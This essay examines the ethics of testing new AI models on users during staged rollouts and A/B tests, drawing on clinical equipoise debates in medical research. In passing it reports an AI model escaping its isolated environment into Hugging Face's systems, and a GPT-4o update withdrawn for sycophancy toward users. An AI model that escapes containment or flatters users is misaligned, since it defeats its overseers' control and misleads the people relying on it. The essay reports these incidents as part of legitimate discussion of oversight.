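# The ethics of testing new AI models on users during staged rollouts

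## How new AI models reach users and what research ethics asks of experiments

AI developers often change the models behind their products, and they usually introduce a new model through a staged rollout. They release it to a growing share of users and decide at each step whether to widen access, hold it or reverse it. During the rollout, they often run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares the results. Website companies used A/B tests on page layouts and advertisements for years before today's chatbots existed.

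Testing a chatbot can affect users more seriously than testing a page layout, because people ask chatbots for personal advice. OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes users turning to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier. If one version gives worse advice about a medicine or a marriage than another, the users who happened to get it bear the consequences of the test. Medical ethicists have debated for decades when it is permissible to assign people at random to treatments that may differ in merit. Whether their answers apply to AI models depends a good deal on how developers run their tests.

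### From a trained model to the public

OpenAI published that post in May 2025, days after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The post includes a plain description of how a ChatGPT update gets out. Engineers try many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine the promising ones into a single candidate model, and put the candidate through a series of checks:

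1. Offline evaluations. The company runs the candidate on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. No user sees the model.
2. Expert spot checks. Staff who know how the company wants its models to behave spend a long time talking to the candidate. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks", and they exist to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss.
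3. Safety evaluations. In May 2025, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The most capable models also went through checks for help with cyberattacks and bioweapons, and through red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.
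4. A small A/B test. A small number of users get the candidate, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.
5. Wider release, during which staff watch early usage and feedback.

The order is sensible because the checks that put no user at risk come first. It also means that the company already has an opinion of the candidate by the fourth step. OpenAI runs the A/B test once it believes the candidate is "potentially a good improvement for our users". The test mostly measures what people like and how much they use the product, which is different from whether the product is good for them.

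In the same post, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, would now block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases and to announce even subtle updates.

The sequence has grown since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company tightened its rules after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage. Employees use it in their real work before the public does, and at that stage it can access the internet, the company's internal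 messages and its source code. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before release, and afterwards investigators look for misuse and misbehaviour that the automatic safeguards missed.

Two of the newer checks use simulations, which can find faults before customers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's test results, has a section on forecasting bad behaviour by simulating deployment on the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a similar document from October, covers mental health conversations with simulated users, hallucinations, and deception of users. Simulated users only approximate real ones, though, so a developer who wants to know how real people respond to a new version has to give it to some of them.

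### Randomisation, arms and control groups

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its model makes fewer factual errors. It randomly splits 2,000 users into two equal groups, called the arms of the experiment. For two weeks, one arm uses the new version, while the other, the control group, keeps the current one. Suppose 120 people in the control group report a wrong answer, compared with 90 in the group with the new version.

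*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) defines the effect of a new version as its average on some measure minus the control group's average. Here, 9% of users with the new version reported an error, compared with 12% of the control group, so the effect is a drop of three percentage points. Luck could account for part of that drop. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the improvement is probably real but might be tiny.

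The coin matters because nothing about a user affects how it lands. Heavy users and anxious users end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so the version itself is the most likely cause of any difference between the groups. Kohavi and Longbotham describe what can go wrong without random assignment. Customers of Microsoft's Office 365 who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more crashes and also tend to stay. If the developer in the example had let people choose their version, the keenest users might well have picked the new one, asked it more questions and reported more errors, making a better model look worse.

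Kohavi and Longbotham give other practical advice that matters for the ethics of these experiments. They recommend running both arms at the same time, because too much else changes from one week to the next. They say an even split gives the most statistical power, but advise starting with a smaller percentage to check for "egregious errors". Staged rollouts and A/B tests commonly overlap at this step, when the developer puts perhaps 1% of users in the new arm, looks for serious problems, and then raises the share. They also recommend a single overall measure of success that responds within a couple of weeks, and warn that a badly chosen measure can make a worse product look successful. When a search engine gets worse, the number of searches rises for a while because people have to try again. Developers can misread a chatbot's usage figures in the same way, since people may be talking to it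 longer because it flatters them rather than because it helps them.

### Four ways to let a model out

An A/B test is the only kind of release with a built-in comparison, so it can best show that the new version caused a difference. It exposes a limited number of people to the new version. The control group is also part of the experiment, since its members keep a version that may turn out to be worse and the developer studies their behaviour too. People in both groups are usually unaware that they are in an experiment.

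Some users may recently have been given a new model without being told. In early November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), that some Codex users had found a model called GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage records from 31 October onwards, while the model menu still showed GPT-6 Astra. In one account about a fifth of the calls had gone to the unannounced model. Developers guessed that OpenAI was running an A/B test by routing requests between the models, which the company had not confirmed. If they were right, the test divided each person's requests between two models, whereas the textbook design keeps each person on one version. Dividing requests would work well enough for comparing single answers, but it would be a poor way to find a harm that builds up over weeks, since every affected user would have used both models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*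 (2026) came out on 17 November, so some people may have been using the model more than two weeks before the company published its safety results.

A staged rollout can also run without a comparison group. The developer widens access from, say, 1% to 10% to everyone, and watches for crashes and complaints. This exposes few people at first and should catch glaring faults. Subtle faults are harder to detect because the developer can only compare results with those from an earlier period.

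Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret complaints without a clean comparison. Users of the company's coding tool had been saying for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic eventually found three causes. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it had introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it had added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a general decline, and staff at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Internal testing had missed the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing, and only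 a broader set of evaluations, run later, showed a 3% drop on one of them. An unrelated internal experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (time to observe a change before extending it) for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

When users know about a change, they can respond to it, as they did in that episode. Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product, and anyone who disliked it could switch back. Most people kept the default, but enough objected that the company reversed the change.

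An opt-in preview, such as the alpha phase OpenAI proposed, exposes only people who asked for it. They know that the version is new and can watch for faults. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and more skilled than the average user, so a preview is weak evidence about how a lonely teenager or a first-time user will fare. A developer could also randomly choose which volunteers get the new version, roughly as a drug trial does. This would give a sound comparison with willing participants, though the findings would apply less well to everyone else.

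Releasing a model to everyone exposes the whole user base at once. At that scale even rare problems will occur, but without a control group the developer may not be able to tell what caused them. Often the old version is also withdrawn. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of that model thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior, and that users called the change "painful". These users had no more say in the change than people in an A/B test have in which version they get.

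### What research ethics demands

The rules for experiments on people grew out of abuses. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the data governance scholar Linnet Taylor traces them to Nazi medical experiments and to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed Black men with syphilis for four decades and withheld treatment from them. The American judges who tried the Nazi doctors set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947. Its first requirement is the subject's voluntary consent, and it also limits risk. The Belmont Report, issued by a US national commission in 1979, is based on the principles of respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In practice, these principles require researchers to obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits, and select subjects fairly.

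Risk is acceptable when the experimenter keeps it as low as the research question allows and the remaining risk is proportionate to what the experiment could achieve. The risk varies widely across tests of AI models. Testing two ways to format a table puts almost nobody at risk, but testing two ways to answer someone in a mental health crisis might endanger that person. The number of users exposed matters as well as the severity of the possible harm, since a test on 1% of a service's 100 million users reaches a million people.

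Fair selection concerns who carries the risk and who gets the benefit. Random assignment helps by giving everyone in the pool the same chance of getting the worse version, but it doesn't make the choice of pool fair. A developer that tried its rougher versions only on people who don't pay, and gave the improvements to subscribers, could randomise perfectly and still be unfair. Equal odds can also be unfair if the same mistake would harm some people in the pool far more than others.

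Consent requires that people understand what the experiment involves and agree to it freely. A/B tests meet this standard least well, because a user who doesn't know there are two versions can't decline one, and may not connect a week of strange answers with a change of model.

Taylor thinks the whole industry fails these standards, and describes generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) as "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation", with "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms". Current regulation, Taylor argues, leaves individuals responsible for their own safety even though they are the subjects of an experiment on society that most of them cannot see. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include this kind of digital testing.

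In that argument, Taylor uses "experiment" to mean both A/B tests and the release of chatbots in general, and counts students cheating in exams and lawyers filing briefs with invented citations among the results. A general release has no comparison groups and perhaps no hypothesis. People can reasonably call it an experiment in the sense that nobody knows how it will turn out, but rules written for controlled trials need some adapting before they can apply to it.

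Taylor's claim about missing checks also looks too strong for late 2026, at least for OpenAI, which now has safety reviews between stages and outside testers for its most capable models. But Taylor is still partly right, because those reviews examine the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI's 2025 list of checks includes no review of the A/B test as an experiment on people. Such a review would cover who is in the pool and what they know about the test. A university researcher with the same plan would normally have to submit these questions to an ethics board. Whether a company must do so depends largely on the legal definition of research.

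### The developer's hunch

Developers run tests because they don't know which version is better. If they knew, the test would be pointless, and giving some users the worse version would be hard to defend. But they are rarely neutral. The new version has taken months of work and passed several rounds of checks, and the people running the test generally expect it to be better. Sometimes one of them suspects it has a particular fault.

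The record from web companies suggests that a hunch about a new version should not count for very much. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they targeted. They also cite estimates that about 10% of Google's experiments led to business changes, and that Netflix considered 90% of what it tried to be wrong. A product team's confidence in its new version therefore doesn't justify saying that the control group is missing out.

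However, the figures come from product features and business measures, and a model that has already passed offline tests and expert review may well be more likely to succeed than an untested idea for a web page. The figures also concern hopes that something will work, while an experienced tester's worry that a version encourages delusions is a different kind of judgment. Product managers' poor record at predicting clicks is no reason to dismiss that worry.

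The developer has an opinion about whether the new model is better but doesn't know for sure, and the users, who have the most at stake, usually don't know there is any question. Doctors who run trials often have strong opinions about the treatments too. Medicine's best-known answer to this difficulty is clinical equipoise, which depends on whether informed experts as a group disagree, rather than on the individual experimenter's hunch.

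## What clinical equipoise requires

Clinical equipoise began as an answer to a problem about doctors' loyalty to their patients in randomised trials. In his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*, the Harvard law professor Charles Fried examined how these trials affect the relationship between doctor and patient. A doctor owes each patient the best care available, but in a randomised trial chance decides who gets which treatment. A doctor who enrols a patient despite thinking one treatment is better accepts that this patient may get the other one so that future patients can benefit from the results.

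### Fried's loyal doctor

In *Equipoise*, London (2020) quotes Fried's description of the doctor's traditional duty as "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health". Under this duty, the doctor must do everything possible to improve the patient's health and nothing that would impair it. It follows that doctors may assign a patient's treatment at random only when they are themselves uncertain which treatment is better for that patient.

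By Fried's standard, a doctor is uncertain between treatments only if each has the same overall value once its benefits and harms are weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two drugs each have a 75% chance of helping, but drug A does more good when it works. In London's account of Fried's view, the doctor has to prescribe A, and the patient cannot enter a trial that compares the two.

Others had said similar things before. Joffe and Truog, in *Equipoise and Randomization*, quote Austin Bradford Hill, who helped design the earliest published randomised trial, a British test of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Hill wrote in 1963 that a doctor could accept random assignment only if he believed the choice of treatment to be "a matter of indifference". But Hill had defended the streptomycin trial on different grounds. There wasn't enough of the drug to treat everyone, and he thought a lottery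 was a fair way to ration it while learning whether it worked.

Fried rejected the idea that randomisation is fair because everyone has the same chance of the better treatment. He wrote that the burden on participants is that their care is "not chosen exclusively out of a concern for their individual well-being" (quoted in Dove 2017, *Book review*, a review of the new edition). Even participants who get the better treatment bear this burden, because the design of the experiment influenced the choice. Fried didn't want to ban trials. He wanted doctors to tell patients everything relevant and let them refuse, and he accepted that medicine might advance more slowly as a result.

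### Two patients are enough to upset the balance

The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman thought the strict rule would make trials nearly impossible. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), he called the state the rule requires "theoretical equipoise", in which one person judges the evidence for two treatments to be exactly balanced. He described it as "balanced on a knife's edge" because any new evidence will tip it.

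A small calculation shows how little evidence it takes. Suppose a doctor regards every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for treatments A and B, so the probability that A is better is 1/2. The doctor then gives A to one patient, who recovers, and B to another, who does not.

The recovery makes high success rates for A more believable, in proportion to how well they predict it. A rate of 80% was twice as likely to produce that recovery as a rate of 40%, so it now deserves twice the weight. If *a* is A's success rate, the doctor's belief about it has changed from a flat line to a slope with density 2*a*. The failure does the reverse for B, whose success rate *b* now has density 2(1 − *b*). For any given value of *a*, the probability that B's rate is lower is 2*a* − *a*². Averaging that over the doctor's beliefs about A gives the probability that A is better:

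P(*a* > *b*) = ∫₀¹ 2*a*(2*a* − *a*²) d*a* = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

After two patients, the doctor should be willing to bet at five to one that A is better. If the next pair of patients goes the same way, the probability that A is better rises to 19/20. Yet hardly anyone would change medical practice based on four patients. If the treatments were identical and two of the four patients were going to recover anyway, both would be in the same arm a third of the time.

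The swing is so large partly because the doctor started with no information. Suppose the doctor had already seen 18 patients on each treatment, and half of each group had recovered. One more success on A and one more failure on B would then raise the probability that A is better from 50% to only about 62%. Fried's loyal doctor would still have to act on this much weaker preference.

Some investigators placed the moral problem at the end of a trial, when the results are close to statistical significance. Freedman answered that the first pair of patients contributes exactly as much to the statistical conclusion as the last pair, so an investigator who worries about enrolling people near the end should have worried after the first pair. Often the evidence favours the new treatment before anyone enrols, because whatever made it seem worth testing counts in its favour. Freedman cites a breast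 cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the doctors meant to recruit them already preferred one of the treatments.

One proposed remedy was to have an independent committee monitor the results and withhold them from the doctors, so that the doctors would not come to favour one treatment. Freedman thought this made matters worse, since doctors have a duty to find out what bears on a patient's treatment. He compared agreeing not to look at the results with failing to phone the laboratory about a patient's test. Another proposal was to accept that participants may give up a little expected benefit for the sake of knowledge. Freedman replied that too few patients would agree, especially among the very ill. That reply is a guess about recruitment rather than a moral argument, and it does not apply where an experimenter can enrol people without asking them.

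London adds that the strict rule allows the wrong studies. If there is already good evidence that two treatments are equally effective, a doctor can be perfectly balanced between them, so the rule lets the trial run to its end even though it will teach almost nothing. But when half the experts strongly prefer A and the other half B, the rule forbids a trial because no individual expert is balanced. Patients still get A or B, depending on where they live or which doctor is on duty. Forbidding the trial doesn't help them, and nobody finds out which half of the experts is wrong.

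### Freedman's two conditions

Freedman's solution was to look for the uncertainty in the profession as a whole. Clinical equipoise exists when there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians about the preferred treatment". Each expert may be quite sure which treatment is better, as long as they don't all agree. Experts may not yet disagree about a new treatment, but equipoise still exists if some evidence favours it and they would soon disagree about it.

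Freedman sets two conditions for an ethical trial:

1. At the start, clinical equipoise must exist about the merits of the treatments that the trial will compare.
2. The design must give good grounds for expecting that a successful trial will end clinical equipoise, with results "convincing enough to resolve the dispute among clinicians".

Under the first condition, researchers may not test a treatment that no expert supports, even if its followers demand it. Freedman's example is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters had pressed for trials. The second condition is easier to forget. A trial that begins amid real disagreement is still unethical if it is too small to change anyone's mind, or if its conditions are so artificial that practising doctors can't use the answer. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports the philosopher Nicolas Fillion's view that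 equipoise must be assailable as well as present.

Even a good trial may not settle a dispute if it comes too late. *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) describes a large American trial of tolbutamide, a diabetes drug already in wide use. In 1970 the researchers announced strong evidence that the drug didn't work and might be harmful, but many doctors refused to believe them. The drug's supporters had by then built theories around it. London and his co-authors think the dispute might have been much shorter if researchers had run trials before so many experts were committed to the drug.

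They suggest picturing a chart that places each expert on a scale from 0% to 100% by how confident they are that A is better than B. Clinical equipoise requires at least a reasonable minority of experts on each side of 50%, but opinion needn't be centred there. In their view, the best time to start a large trial of a new treatment is when most experts still prefer the old one but a minority has begun to favour the new. A trial at that point can change many people's minds, in either direction, before rival camps form.

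The chart also shows that one of the two conditions can hold without the other. If expert opinion is spread evenly across the scale, nobody in a trial gets a treatment that all the experts consider inferior. But such wide disagreement may mean that the underlying science is immature, in which case laboratory work or a small early study might do more to settle the question, at less risk to participants.

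### Taking part with a strong preference

Freedman holds that an investigator who is convinced that B is better may still enrol patients in a trial of A against B. He imagines an ethics committee asking the investigators whether they would want B for themselves or their families, and the investigators saying yes. Freedman does not think this answer rules out the trial, though many people would.

His reason is that medical knowledge belongs to the profession. Doctors are licensed after they show that they have learned what the profession has validated, "not after they reveal a superior capacity for guessing". In a malpractice case, a court compares a doctor's conduct with what other competent doctors do. No one could fairly accuse a doctor of malpractice for failing to act on a private preference if the evidence for it would not convince colleagues. So if the profession is divided, both A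 and B count as good medicine, even when the individual doctor prefers one. But the investigators have to recognise that colleagues they consider responsible and competent prefer the other treatment.

This argument works better for hunches than for well-founded opinions, and Freedman seems to have recognised this. He allows investigators to enrol patients despite a strong preference, but says that if the preference is based on more than a hunch, they may have a duty to tell patients about it. They would also explain that other experts disagree, and that the patient could as easily have met a doctor with the opposite view. Patients who trust their own doctor's judgment more than the profession's may then refuse to take part.

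Some of Freedman's allies still wanted a check by the individual doctor. In *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), Paul Miller and Charles Weijer compared Fried's version with Freedman's and went on to argue that both the profession and the treating doctor have a role. According to London, they eventually proposed that a doctor may offer a trial unless the doctor thinks doing so would be medically irresponsible and has evidence for this that ought to convince colleagues. London suspects this rule either demands less than a doctor's ordinary duty to a patient or brings back Fried's problem.

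### When equipoise ends

Evidence that leans one way does not end clinical equipoise. Freedman holds that it ends when the accumulated results convince the people monitoring them that "no open-minded clinician informed of the results would still favor A". Practising doctors usually haven't seen the interim results, so the investigators or the monitoring committee must judge what those doctors would think if they had.

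The earlier arithmetic helps show why this takes longer. The four patients left the uninformed doctor 95% sure that A was better. If another expert had already seen B succeed in 12 of 18 patients and A in only 6 of 18, that expert would have been about 97% sure before the trial that B was better, and would still be about 89% sure after the same four patients. Both would have reasoned correctly from what they knew, yet they would still disagree. Freedman's rule lets the trial continue until the evidence is strong enough to persuade people like the second expert.

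Equipoise may end well before the trial is due to finish. A side effect may be much worse than anyone expected, or the results may settle the question for one identifiable group of patients but not for the rest. If equipoise ends, the investigators may have to stop the trial and offer the better treatment to everyone who took part. A stopping rule can specify some of these conditions in advance, but a statistical threshold may not match the point at which experts change their minds. Freedman asks whether a trial with a strong, settled trend must continue merely because others insist on "an arbitrary statistical bench mark".

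Evidence from outside a trial can also end equipoise. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, discuss cancer trials that run for years and keep adding new treatments. During such a trial, ordinary care may improve so much that the control arm becomes outdated. They ask whether equipoise should be reconfirmed each time a new arm opens, and by whom. They still consider clinical equipoise central to judging conventional two-arm trials, but find it much harder to apply to these open-ended designs.

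### London's admissible options

The philosopher Alex John London has reworked Freedman's idea so that it no longer depends on anyone being a doctor. He points out that economists, psychologists and public health researchers also run randomised trials that put people at risk. If equipoise rested on a doctor's duty to patients, the same study would have to meet one moral standard when a doctor led it and another when an economist did. London instead bases the requirement on what free and equal people owe one another. On that basis, one can also ask what software companies owe their users, even though engineers are not physicians. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody instead conclude from the difference between research and medical care that equipoise should be dropped altogether.

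London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, sets out the following principles:

- Social value: researchers may run a study only if they can reasonably expect it to produce information that supports better treatments or better clinical practice.
- Concern for welfare: it is wrong to give a person one option while knowing, or having credible grounds to believe, that another available option is better.
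- Equal regard: people who are alike in the relevant ways should get the same care and concern, and researchers may not care less about some participants' interests in order to advance science or help others.
- No impermissible gambles: if it is wrong to give a person option C outright when option A is available, it is also wrong to enter that person in a lottery that carries any chance of C.

London reconciles concern for welfare with the trials that Freedman wanted to allow. In these trials, experts disagree about whether treatment A or B is better, and each side has credible grounds for its view. London calls an option admissible for a person if at least one informed, responsible group of experts would recommend it for that person. If a competent doctor would prescribe B to a patient, then giving the patient B in a trial does not fall below proper care, even if another doctor would have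 prescribed A. The principle forbids options that the whole expert community regards as inferior.

Every treatment a trial might assign must be admissible for the particular patient. Experts may disagree about the best drug for a disease in general and still agree that one of the drugs would be dangerous for a patient with damaged kidneys. That patient should not enter a trial that might assign that drug. Researchers can check this at enrolment by asking representatives of each expert camp whether they would give their favoured treatment to that patient. The statistician Joseph Kadane automated the check by using decision models in place of the experts.

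London's later account also limits the test to cases where people's basic interests are at stake, meaning the health, abilities and freedoms they need to form and pursue a plan of life. Minor discomforts and preferences don't count. For example, effective treatments exist for baldness and mild hay fever, but researchers may still give some willing participants a placebo, because going without treatment for a while does not threaten their basic interests. By the same reasoning, a company would not need experts to be divided before it tested table formats, but it probably would before it tested answers to people in a mental health crisis.

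### Why the odds do not matter but the options do

Suppose that treatments A, B and C are each supported by a group of competent experts. A patient may then properly receive any of the three, depending on which expert treats them. If a lottery assigns the treatment instead, the patient still gets one that an expert could permissibly have given them directly. Changing the odds affects only how often each treatment is given, so equipoise gives no reason to object to an even split, to odds of one to two to two, or to a nine-in-ten chance of A. London argues that, for the same reason, researchers may change the odds during a trial, as adaptive randomisation does, so long as every option stays admissible.

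Freedman's and London's versions of equipoise don't require a trial to give everyone an equal chance of each treatment, or require any individual to be evenly undecided between treatments. People sometimes mistakenly infer that the chances must be equal because the word "equipoise" suggests equal weights.

An inadmissible option is different because making it unlikely does not make it acceptable. If no responsible expert would recommend option D, and a trial gives each of 1,000 people a 1% chance of receiving it, about ten people will get D. Each will have received something that every expert knew to be worse than an available alternative, and the low odds of receiving it do not justify that. Lowering the chance to 0.1% would reduce the expected number to one, but it would be no more acceptable to treat that person this way.

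London's principle concerns what the researchers do, so it rules out D even though everyone accepts small risks and a 0.1% chance of D may be less dangerous than the drive to the hospital. The researchers could have left D out of the lottery, and they included it knowing that whoever drew it would be worse off. An admissible treatment can also turn out badly, perhaps more often than anyone hoped, but when the researchers assigned it, some competent people believed it was the patient's best chance.

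London notes that equipoise removes only one kind of objection. A lottery over admissible options can still be a poor experiment, and then it may fail the test of social value. For example, a trial might compare the success rates of two treatments and assign nine in ten people to one of them. If results vary by about the same amount in each arm, it would need roughly 2,800 participants to match the precision of an evenly split trial with 1,000. The extra participants would not receive bad care, but the researchers would need a good reason to involve so many more people than the question requires.

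The least settled part of the test is who counts as a responsible group of experts. London refers sometimes to one expert community and sometimes to "a reasonable minority", and London and colleagues leave open how large that minority must be. London replies that every version of equipoise must decide when to stop treating a dissenting view as reasonable, and that dissenters sometimes turn out to be right. Licensing, specialist training and published evidence at least narrow down whose opinion should count in medicine.

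## Objections to equipoise as a moral requirement

Freedman and London both require trials to satisfy equipoise, though for different reasons. The bioethicist Franklin Miller and the physician Howard Brody want to drop the requirement. Their objection began with a dispute over placebos. In 1994 two epidemiologists, Rothman and Michels, condemned trials that give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. Miller thought some of those trials were justified. Miller and Brody (2007) recall in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* that he saw his defence of them conflicted with equipoise and asked Brody to help him argue against the requirement.

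### Research is not treatment

Their best-known argument appeared in 2003, in Miller and Brody's *A critique of clinical equipoise*. Różyńska (2021), in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*, breaks it into steps:

1. The goal and nature of an activity determine which ethical standards apply to it.
2. Medicine aims at the good of a particular patient. Research aims at general knowledge that will help future patients.
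3. The two aims conflict. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance and follows a fixed protocol, so it cannot also be devoted to doing what is best for each person in it.
4. Research therefore needs its own ethical standards, and researchers do not owe their subjects the best available care.

Equipoise was meant to reconcile trials with a doctor's duty to each patient. If researchers never had that duty, there is no conflict for equipoise to resolve.

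Miller and Brody think ethicists are making a mistake that patients often make. In 1982 Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients and found that the patients did not appreciate the difference between research and treatment. They called this the therapeutic misconception. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, report that researchers still had no consistent definition of it 25 years later, though the basic idea is clear enough. Miller and Brody think an ethicist who asks whether each arm of a trial would pass as good medical care has the same misconception.

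Miller and Brody also find Freedman's picture of a good doctor odd. In a double-blind trial, the doctor gives each patient a randomly chosen drug without knowing what it is. A doctor who did this in ordinary practice would be "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine", even if every drug were respectable. They argue that doctors owe each patient an individual judgment, so holding researchers to the same standard would mean forbidding randomisation altogether.

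Critics suggest that part of equipoise's appeal comes from treating two principles as one. The first, which everybody accepts, is that a trial needs an open question. The second is that nobody in a trial should get a treatment known to be inferior. Suppose a new drug for depression looks promising, but nobody knows whether it beats a placebo. A placebo-controlled trial would address an open question but break the second principle, because placebos are known to be inferior to existing antidepressants.

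Freedman would have compared a new antidepressant with an existing one. Miller and Brody reply that depression comes and goes, and that many patients improve on a placebo. If half the patients in each arm get better, both drugs may have worked or neither.

The critics' most awkward example for defenders of equipoise involves two studies of people with major depression. In both, patients go without treatment for six weeks, in the first so that scientists can scan their brains and in the second because they are in the placebo arm of a drug trial. Defenders usually apply equipoise only to treatments, and judge purely scientific procedures by whether researchers have minimised the risks and whether the knowledge is worth them. So the scanning study might pass while the drug trial fails, although the patients run the same risk in both. The placebo patients might even do slightly better, since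 placebos sometimes help.

I find the first step of the main argument the hardest to accept.

Researchers may owe their subjects duties that don't come from the aims of medicine or science, just as a builder's duty not to drop bricks on passers-by doesn't come from the aim of putting up a house. So even if researchers don't have a doctor's duty to their subjects, it may still be wrong for them to knowingly give someone the worse of two options.

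### What Miller and Brody would put in its place

Miller and Brody favour a framework that Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady published in 2000, which aims to stop researchers from exploiting their subjects. As Różyńska lists them, it has seven requirements:

- The question has social value.
- The methods can answer it.
- Researchers select subjects fairly.
- The balance of risks and benefits is favourable.
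- Independent reviewers examine the study.
- Subjects give informed consent.
- Researchers respect subjects throughout, which includes letting them withdraw, protecting their privacy, telling them about new risks and looking after their welfare.

A worthless or badly designed study cannot justify even a small risk, whatever the subjects have agreed to. Nor does a valuable question justify an otherwise unacceptable risk. Between those limits, Miller and Brody want reviewers to look at the details of each study, including why people might join. Reviewers might then approve a placebo trial in mild depression, but they would reject a trial that withheld a life-saving drug.

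The framework's weak point is the word "favourable". London objects that the framework has no method for measuring the value of the knowledge a trial might produce, or for weighing it against a participant's health. Under equipoise, an ethics committee can at least ask experts a definite question, which is whether any of them would recommend this treatment for this person.

Official guidance has moved towards the critics' position. Różyńska traces the change in the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people. The 1996 version allowed placebos only where no proven treatment existed. A note added in 2002 also allowed them for compelling scientific reasons, or where the condition was minor and the placebo added no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

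### Can equipoise do without the doctor?

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller (a different Miller) answered the critique in *Rehabilitating equipoise*. Their main reply, quoted in Schwab's *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* (2004), is that even an ethics centred on consent has to recognise "fiduciary obligations and broader social standards" that limit what consent can justify. A fiduciary obligation is a duty to act for someone who has entrusted their interests to you, as patients do with doctors. Weijer and Paul Miller apply Fried's version of equipoise to that relationship. On their account, Freedman's version serves a public role. It helps the state protect its citizens and gives review boards a standard for when a trial may go ahead.

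Schwab objects that patients have no say in whether equipoise exists, although the trial uses their bodies. Schwab also argues that if each doctor must be personally uncertain as well, equipoise becomes fragile again, which is the problem Freedman wanted to remove. The reply also largely assumes what Franklin Miller and Brody deny. They accept that a doctor has fiduciary duties but dispute that the same duties apply in research.

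London avoids that dispute by grounding equipoise in what free and equal people owe one another. He can grant that a researcher isn't the subject's doctor and still hold that nobody may treat one person's health as less important than another's for the sake of knowledge. Random assignment isn't a problem for his view either, because he doesn't claim that a trial is personal care. He claims only that every option a subject might be assigned must be one that a responsible expert would recommend.

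His version also seems to treat the two depression studies alike. If untreated depression threatens participants' basic interests, they should get competent care whether the study tests a drug or scans their brains. This removes the inconsistency, but it also forbids a study that many review boards might approve.

London answers the objection that equipoise confuses research with treatment, but that answer doesn't show that a well-informed adult must not volunteer for the worse option. He calls it paternalistic to bar patients from a trial just because one doctor has a firm preference. Franklin Miller and Brody could say the same about barring them because every doctor has one. London would reply that in the first case the patient could properly have received either treatment anyway. That is true, but it doesn't explain why consent should make no difference in the second case.

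### Whose uncertainty, and how much of it?

Some critics accept the idea behind equipoise but complain that nobody can say exactly what it requires. Freedman opens his paper by describing equipoise as uncertainty "on the part of the clinical investigator", but later locates that uncertainty in the profession as a whole. Later sources differ on which version they use. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* gives his definition as uncertainty among experts, "not necessarily on the part of the individual investigator". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* defines it as the investigator's uncertainty. The definition can matter a good deal in practice. The same glossary describes how a planned US government trial of a hepatitis B vaccine in Guinea-Bissau came to a halt in 2026 over ethical concerns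 that centred on equipoise.

The philosopher Scott Gelfand argued that Freedman's requirement can be read in at least two ways, and that the best reading forbids too many trials. Freedman had made the same complaint about Fried. Gifford went further and argued that no single reading provides clear and reasonable guidance.

Suppose 100 experts are comparing treatments A and B. If 60 are sure A is better and 40 are sure B is, they disagree although none of them is in doubt, whereas all 100 could be unsure without disagreeing. Now suppose early results leave 97 in favour of A and three holding out for B. If any disagreement is enough for equipoise, those three can keep the trial going. If equipoise requires widespread doubt, it may end long before the trial has produced a convincing answer.

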